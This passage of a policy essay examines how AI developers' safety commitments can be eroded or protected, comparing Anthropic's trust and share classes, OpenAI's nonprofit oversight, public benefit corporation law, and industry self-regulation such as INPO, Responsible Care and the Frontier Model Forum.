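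Anthropic's change is the clearest case of erosion in a framework's text. Unlike the new pause, the old one applied even when competitors were close behind, when a company is most tempted to carry on. The revision also reduced an obvious commercial cost. Anthropic could defend the second condition by arguing that experience since 2023 has shown that rivals will not stop, so a pause by one company would let others take the lead without making anyone safer.

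That would be evidence about what the measure achieves, but it needs more support than the behaviour of rivals alone. In Gan's model of the race between developers, rivals partly match one developer's slowdown, so a pause has some effect. It also matters whether the developers that would take the lead are more dangerous than the one that pauses. The difficulty of meeting the old standard is a poor reason to drop the promise to pause, because the promise was meant for the situation in which Anthropic could not meet that standard.

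The new risk reports may help outsiders notice danger, but they don't require anyone to stop. The revision therefore counts as erosion, though Anthropic made it openly. It may even have been the right decision if Anthropic would have broken its earlier promise when it mattered. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as its delay in November shows, but competitors and customers can no longer count on it to do so.

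Most of the weakenings in Zhu's study can't be classified from the text alone, so the 75% does not measure erosion. Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" might reflect better safeguards, since the company still promises not to release a high-risk model externally without strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack. Google DeepMind's change is more puzzling. One of its thresholds had applied when AI substantially sped up AI development, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number, yet DeepMind described such definitions as "sharpened" when it announced the change. DeepMind may have learned that a doubling was the wrong threshold, but it would then need to specify the right one.

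## Charters, trusts and boards that can overrule investors

Anthropic chose to delay training in November, and it can end the delay whenever it is satisfied. A firmer commitment needs someone who can hold managers to it without answering to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people **mission guardians**, because they can put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' wishes. They include the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board. Other companies write a mission into their charters or rely on founders with extra votes. Each of these arrangements can be undone, and how much protection it gives depends largely on who can undo it.

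### Writing the mission into the charter

The owner of the ammonia plant could put monthly inspections into the company's charter. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the directors would then have to propose any change, and holders of a majority of the votes would have to approve it, unless the charter required a larger majority. Managers could not quietly drop the inspections, but shareholders who also wanted to save the money could still approve a proposal from the directors to remove them.

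Few companies put anything so specific in a charter. Most state a broad purpose, as a public benefit corporation must. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance this purpose with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

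That duty gives directors more freedom to refuse a takeover, which removes one cause of amoral drift. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders because he was offering so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public too.

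But a duty to balance interests rarely compels directors to choose safety. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over the balance, not people harmed by an AI model. The shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so many investors can meet the test, but they usually complain that a company made too little money. If they did sue, a court would accept any informed decision by directors who had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Since 2020, a simple majority of the votes has also been enough to turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary company.

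Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic plans to do so annually. Its *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed itself, although its trustees contributed a closing commentary.

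There is little evidence of how directors behave when a public benefit becomes very expensive to pursue. ABC News names only a few publicly traded public benefit corporations, including the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. None of them has had to decide whether to hold back its main product because it might cause a catastrophe.

### Giving someone else the votes

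Founders can keep control of a company by holding **special voting shares**, which carry more votes than the shares sold to the public. In 2025, 41% of companies listing in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). These shares protect founders from investors but do not bind them to any commitment. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through such shares, and Meta still loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models.

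The directors of a nonprofit parent usually choose their own successors. The parent must use its assets for its charitable purpose. If it does not, the state's attorney general can sue it, but members of the public generally cannot.

A **purpose trust** holds property to advance a goal, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for named people. A company's founder can give such a trust shares that carry votes but no right to profits. The trustees then vote as they think the purpose requires. A trust agreement, which may be private, sets out who can replace the trustees or end the trust.

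In Denmark, many founders have left controlling stakes in their companies to foundations, which spend the dividends on research or other good causes. Such a foundation wants its company to earn money, because dividends pay for its grants, but it may be more patient than other shareholders because it does not plan to sell.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles rather than a corporate charter, declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise leaves OpenAI to decide which rivals are safety-conscious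 and how close they are.

The nonprofit needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. An investor whose $10 million stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion would have kept $1 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. The cap limited investors' gains from an extraordinary success, but they still wanted the company to grow quickly until they reached it.

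OpenAI's investors had no vote on its nonprofit's board. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter's summary of their paper. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

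OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, but not the cooperation of the people who built the models. A few large investors could not have removed the board, but the staff, as superstakeholders, could make its decision worthless by refusing to work under it. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the poorly explained decision may have mattered to them as much as money.

Accounts differ on how far the episode concerned safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors apparently acted partly for safety reasons. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. If WilmerHale was right, the directors were not enforcing a safety commitment. A board that did try to enforce one would still face the same threat from its staff.

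### What the attorneys general required in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring it completed in October turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and ended the caps on returns. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

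- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and disregard investors' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

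OpenAI's mission statement changed in the other direction. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had finally dropped the word "safely" after repeated changes over those nine years. The new conditions are more useful than that word was, even though removing it looks like repeal. The second condition specifies what a director should do when a launch is both profitable and risky, which "safely" did not.

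The committee's power is also narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, and easier to use because the committee can delay one model without provoking a fight over who runs the company. But the people overseeing the business are not very independent of it. Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. A director who has supported a launch on one board is unlikely to oppose it on the other. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, so a $100 billion rise in the company's value would have made the Foundation about $26 billion richer. That money is for charity, but it still gives the Foundation a financial reason to approve a launch.

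An attorney general can enforce the conditions, and California showed it was willing to take OpenAI to court when it sued the company over its safeguards in November 2026. A private suit by Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, failed. He accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

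### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gave it the right to elect a growing number of directors over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It can now choose four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language article from the Wall Street Journal that calls the trust opaque.

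Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October, the four serving trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they do not manage the company or set its strategy.

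The filing added a second centre of control. It describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it carry a share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
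| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share decides most stockholder votes, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days.

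According to Lichtenberg, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave each with about $4 billion. They would lose none of their control, which no longer depends on how many ordinary shares they own. This should make them less sensitive to the share price than most chief executives, though $4 billion is still a large financial interest.

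Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Stockholders will then need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect, which slows both hostile bidders and investors who think the company has become careless.

### Can stockholders still end the trust?

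Before the listing, Anthropic's stockholders could, with a large enough majority, end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's earlier charters, reports that changing the trust's provisions required a vote that reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold". *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force just before the listing let stockholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The pseudonymous writer inferred that the kill switch must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

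Under the terms in the October filing, outside investors are very unlikely to be able to use such a switch on their own. Public holders can never have more than 49.9% of the general votes, and the filing warns that they will usually be unable to affect any result. A supermajority of all the votes would need the founders' support, unless the founders were deadlocked, in which case their share of the votes would follow the public's.

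However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. In September, Business Standard had reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate matters (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). The filing also provides for the Class T stock ceasing to exist, in which case directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

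On Mowshowitz's reading, the listing has moved the power to remove the trust from investors to insiders. Amazon or a pension fund can no longer hope to organise its removal, which protects the trust from people with no commitment to the mission. But Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Anthropic's employees might use their vote to defend a precaution. They also hold very valuable shares and options, so if a precaution threatened most of their wealth, they would have a strong reason to vote with founders who wanted to drop it.

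### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may give in to investors, as most critics fear, but may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss fully independent guardians for bad judgement, and there is no obvious way to reward them for good judgement when the goal is as open as benefiting society. Such guardians may therefore harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

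The main case is Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides set up a separate board for the company, with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

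In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered the sales inconsistent with the social mission. The announcement set off counter-boycotts, and several American states sold investments in Unilever. The directors and Unilever fought several lawsuits. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

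Fried and Reiter add that Unilever's chief executive resigned and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The ice cream dispute probably explains only part of this. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors learned that it had tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the paper's disputes, but he does not say which one.

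The case also fits the opposite criticism, that the guardians were weaker than their legal powers suggested. Unilever got its way in Israel because it controlled the business. The guardians could start an expensive fight but not win it, which was also true of OpenAI's directors in 2023. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as their second case of double trouble, because the board's action nearly destroyed the company and several of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

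Two failures are too few to show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which guardians could overrule investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit, and the third, Anthropic, had not had a crisis. Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison for AI safety, because a boycott expresses a moral position that many customers reject, whereas most customers would presumably support holding back a model that could help someone make a weapon.

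Still, the argument is right that a guardian with a vague mission and one drastic power is badly designed, because it will either do nothing or cause a crisis. The Navy's SUBSAFE reviewers avoid this problem because they guard only against flooding and failure to surface, and they can refuse to approve a particular piece of work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a single release, is closer to that model than the board that dismissed Altman was.

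Fried and Reiter expect future companies to prefer a kill switch, and accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. It leaves guardians most vulnerable when they insist on expensive precautions. Nobody will organise a vote to remove guardians who hold back a model at a cost of $5 million, but if the cost is $50 billion, everyone with a large stake has a reason to try.

### Guardians who do too little

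Trustees who meet occasionally also have to judge a company that employs thousands of specialists. They mostly learn about its models from the people they are supposed to oversee, just as the shuttle programme's safety staff relied on the people they oversaw. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company, and a former White House official, according to KSL. Both have run or overseen large organisations, but neither could personally check whether a test for dangerous abilities was sound, so they would need their own budget for outside experts.

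Trustees with no financial interest in the company have one less reason to approve a risky launch, but that doesn't give them a reason to stop one. Confronting the founders may damage the company and the trustees' own reputations, while few people will notice if they stay quiet and nothing goes wrong. Trustees also depend on each other for re-election after a year, so one who objects too often may not be re-elected.

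The trust may also lack the will to use its power. Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that his seat was still empty on October 7. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. For about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one because it had not filled the vacancy. Good candidates may have been hard to find, and no public dispute depended on that seat. But a trust that intended to challenge management would probably have moved faster.

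Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. The trust can still be useful, because trustees can influence a company by choosing sensible directors and raising concerns early, though outsiders would see little of either. Ben & Jerry's directors had about twenty years of private disagreements before their public one, so the lack of a public dispute at Anthropic is only weak evidence that its trustees are passive.

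### What foundation owners protect

Foundations owned large companies long before AI developers had guardians. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote Danish research showing that about 60% of these companies last 40 years, compared with 10% of others. If the risk were the same every year, about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies and 5.6% of the others would fail to survive each year.

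Foundations' behavior may not explain all of this gap. Founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded, and a foundation that refuses to sell prevents a takeover that would end the company's independent existence. The lower debt is more encouraging for safety, because Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries at American workplaces rose when companies borrowed more.

But survival is poor evidence that a company would keep an expensive promise to outsiders, because a company can last for a century by being good at protecting itself. A charitable foundation owns almost all of Bosch, the German engineering group, but this did little to protect the people breathing exhaust fumes when Bosch supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly.

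Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, shows that a foundation can act decisively. Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, as the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation wanted faster changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chairman and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chairman took over. The foundation had the power that Anthropic's trustees have and used it to improve commercial performance.

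Fried and Reiter distinguish Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the chocolate maker controlled by a trust, from OpenAI and Anthropic because the missions of the first two companies' owners mostly agree with investors' interests. When Novo Nordisk sells more medicine, it helps patients and pays for the grants made by the foundation that controls it. Foundation owners have rarely had to choose between their mission and most of their company's value, but the body that guards an AI developer's mission may face that choice.

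### Who can undo each design

The five questions about safeguards separate these designs more clearly than their legal names do.

| Design | Who can change it? | Who sees a change? | Who can object? | What does a breach cost? | Who can remove the guardian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | The board and a majority of votes | Anyone who reads the charter | Shareholders | A shareholder lawsuit | Shareholders, who elect the directors |
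| Public benefit corporation | The board and a majority of votes | Shareholders, with a report at least every two years | Shareholders with 2% or, if listed, $2 million of stock | Usually a court order at most | Shareholders, who elect the directors |
| Founders' voting shares | The founders | The public, if the company is listed | Other shareholders, without enough votes to win | Mainly reputation | Nobody, until the shares lapse |
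| OpenAI's nonprofit parent | The Foundation's board, after notice to two attorneys general | The attorneys general | The attorneys general and the safety committee | A halted release or a state lawsuit | Its own directors, or in practice the staff |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Mostly insiders | The trustees and the directors they choose | Directors can lose their seats | The other trustees, or founders and employees by ending the trust |
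| Danish foundation owner | The foundation's board, within its statutes | The state authority that supervises foundations | That authority | The company's directors can lose their seats | Its own board, or the authority in serious cases |

OpenAI's arrangement looks strongest on paper, mainly because two attorneys general can enforce it. OpenAI accepted it because it began as a charity and needed them not to block its restructuring, so a new company has no reason to accept similar terms. Anthropic's trust has more independent members but fewer ways to learn about a problem and no outside enforcer of comparable power.

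All six designs protect a mission or a group of decision-makers, and a company can drop a particular promise without changing either. Anthropic's trust was more than two years old when the company gave up most of its pause commitment in February 2026. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent the whole time that its alignment team reportedly did not receive the computing power it had been promised. A company that wanted its guardians to protect specific commitments could require their written consent before it weakened its safety framework, and publish their reasons. It would also have to let them see budgets and staffing, because it could otherwise make cuts there without their knowledge.

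## Industries that police their own members

Engineers at a company's competitors can usually tell whether its safety tests are sound, while trustees and directors often cannot. If one company's accident would hurt them all, competitors also have a reason to check. In industry self-regulation, companies form an association that writes rules for its members and, in stronger versions, inspects them. The DNA suppliers' screening consortium is one example. The most admired example is in nuclear power, while self-policing in the chemical industry has a much worse reputation.

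### How INPO checks a nuclear plant

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 destroyed a reactor and damaged public trust in other reactors. By the end of that year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Jeff Place, one of its executives (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

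The NRC, the federal regulator, checks whether a plant complies with the law. INPO holds plants to a higher standard that the industry has set for itself, and it works like this:

1. Each plant sends INPO data on its equipment, output and mishaps. INPO uses the data to decide which of four levels of attention the plant needs.
2. A team that includes engineers from other utilities visits the plant and watches people work.
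3. The team writes up each serious weakness and its causes as an "area for improvement", and INPO follows the plant's efforts to correct it.
4. INPO gives the plant an overall grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst.
5. Chief executives meet to discuss the results. Attendance is compulsory, and those with weak plants must explain to the others what they are doing about it.
6. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

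Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes meetings where INPO's president showed chief executives every utility's latest grade, by name. An executive with a 4 could hardly blame hostile bureaucrats, because engineers from other utilities had helped inspect his plant. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," the chairman of one utility told Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

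INPO keeps its grades private. This probably makes engineers more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is strict. The chief executives of the utilities it inspects sit on its board, so they could weaken it.

Embarrassing a plant's managers does not always make them improve. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's leaders left only after the shutdown and after INPO had condemned the plant's recovery plan. INPO had understood the problem early, but it needed a regulator that could close the plant.

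INPO has more formal power over training. An accrediting board reviews each utility's training programmes every six years, and three of the five people who decide each case must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC relies on these decisions and checks the process every year.

### Why one utility cares about another's accident

Rees's title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, makes part of this shared risk a legal obligation to pay. A large reactor's owner must buy $500 million of liability insurance for the site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, though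 it could spread the payments over several years.

In 1979 the maximum liability payment was only $5 million per reactor, so it cannot have been the main reason for founding INPO. Utilities had more to fear from the public or the government closing their plants. The 900-megawatt reactor in the earlier example lost $432,000 for each idle day, so a one-year shutdown would cost its owner about $158 million, as much as today's maximum liability payment.

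But a shared risk is not enough to make companies careful. In the two-firm example, each firm dropped its precaution anyway, because it could take customers from its rival. Most of INPO's founders, by contrast, had a regional monopoly, so a utility that neglected maintenance could not use the savings to win its neighbour's customers. Utilities could also teach each other how to run a plant without helping a competitor.

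### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, Claims Journal reported. Automatic shutdowns also became much rarer during the 1980s. Camacho cites a 1998 study in which Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

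INPO's contribution is very hard to separate from everything else that changed. Every utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Over the same period, the NRC became stricter, the technology improved, and operators gained experience. When utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, output at those reactors rose by about 10 percentage points. That adds about 5 points to the average for all reactors, a sixth of the 30-point rise.

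INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the remaining credit. It examines corporate management, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) largely leaves alone. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a conference transcript, the agency's top staff official says INPO has sometimes noticed a plant declining before the NRC did, while the plant still met every regulation. But nobody can reliably quantify INPO's share, and Place himself gives utility staff most of the credit.

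These figures are also a better guide to common faults than to catastrophes. Recovering from an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Place, so utilities have a commercial reason to prevent one. The Millstone and Davis-Besse plants both deteriorated while their owners belonged to INPO.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in response to the industry's poor public image, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters including pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. But they assessed their own progress, and the association did not send inspectors or expel companies that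 fell short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the typical total for its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

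Lenox describes how such a programme can go wrong. Companies with bad records may be especially keen to join, because they have the most to gain from being seen as members. Once they have joined, they can relax their efforts. And if the whole industry's reputation improves, every company benefits, whether or not it has done any of the work.

Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole chemical industry was getting cleaner in these years, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. Anyone who looked only at Responsible Care's members would have seen their emissions fall and might have credited the program. INPO's admirers could be making a similar mistake, since there are no non-members to compare with its members.

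Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. In two studies published in 2013, the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants but had about two-thirds fewer accidents. Both estimates depend on how well the studies adjusted for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. But the contrast is plausible, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on its neighbours.

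The trade association tightened the programme after this criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify. It later required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he and his colleagues published this research in 2005, before most members had completed the new audits, so it cannot show that the audits caused the change. The auditors check a company's procedures, which can be in order while its emissions stay high.

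King's research also suggests that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. Barnett and King found signs that the programme reduced the harm one member's troubles did to the rest of the industry. But a company that suffers less from another member's accident has less reason to make that member operate safely.

### When self-policing works

The two programmes differed in several ways that could explain their records:

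| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Does one member's accident hurt the others? | Yes, severely | Yes, but less as public fears eased |
| Can a member win customers by cutting safety? | Not when utilities founded it | Yes |
| Do people from outside the company inspect it? | Yes | No |
| Does a bad result cost the company anything? | Standing among peers, and possibly higher premiums | Very little |
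| Do nearly all the dangerous companies belong? | Yes | No |
| Can a regulator step in when persuasion fails? | Yes, and it can close a plant | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes |

Two cases cannot show which of these conditions matter most. Inspection and penalties for failure seem hard to do without, because King and Lenox found members lagging when Responsible Care had neither. Freedom from competition may matter mainly at the start. INPO kept all its members after half the reactors passed to companies selling electricity in competitive markets, and researchers have not found that safety declined at those reactors.

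### Startups that have not joined INPO

New reactor companies began to test INPO's influence over the nuclear industry in 2026. Nine were taking part in a federal pilot programme that aimed to have advanced reactors running by July 4. In April, Camacho reported that only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

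That answer is reasonable for a company that has nothing to inspect yet. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and many startups are years from selling electricity. Many companies also don't share this reluctance. INPO had confidentiality agreements with seven more and was in early contact with another five.

Still, several of the conditions that held INPO together are weaker for the startups. They compete with each other for investors and customers, and Place acknowledges that they want to protect their designs. If an accident elsewhere turns the public against nuclear power, a company without a working reactor has no income to lose, although it could lose future business. The Price-Anderson Act makes companies share the bill for an accident only if their reactors produce at least 100 megawatts, and many of the new designs are smaller. An established utility therefore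 has more to lose from a startup's carelessness than a startup has to lose from the utility's.

The startups may join INPO later if insurers or the regulator give them a reason to. An insurer could charge more to cover a reactor that INPO has not examined. Companies that seek an ordinary NRC licence must meet the NRC's training rule, which gives them a reason to work with INPO's accreditors. But the NRC has cited the industry's strong safety record, including INPO's work, to justify plans to do fewer inspections itself. If the NRC cuts inspections too far, INPO will lose some of the regulatory backing it needed at Peach Bottom.

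### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The Forum pays for independent safety research and has an agreement under which members can share safety information. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has published little about how it works.

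The Forum can choose whom to admit and can recommend good practice. It has no announced power to inspect a member's models, grade its precautions, fine it or delay a release. In this respect it is closer to the original Responsible Care than to INPO, the much more intrusive body that nuclear utilities set up voluntarily. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for the Forum from aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, and argue that voluntary bodies can make good use of companies' expertise.

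AI developers share some of the nuclear utilities' fear of a disaster at another company, because governments might restrict them all if one company's model caused a catastrophe. But AI developers compete directly for customers, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a company trains its models. A utility that prevents reactor breakdowns can also sell more electricity, whereas an AI developer that holds back a model for safety usually sells less.

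### The call for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had written "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed that developers should pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had called the direction correct. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to help build the means to slow development if necessary.

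In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had begun working with such evaluators by November.

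Resident evaluators could give the industry the inspections it lacks. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The history of Peach Bottom supports him. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it, but no American regulator can shut the operation down the way the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant.

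The four leaders did not agree on how much to slow down or who would decide. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they had wanted regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. He and others warned that China would catch up. Amodei accepted part of the argument about China, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed.

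On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the signatories endorsed four levels of checks on their work, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

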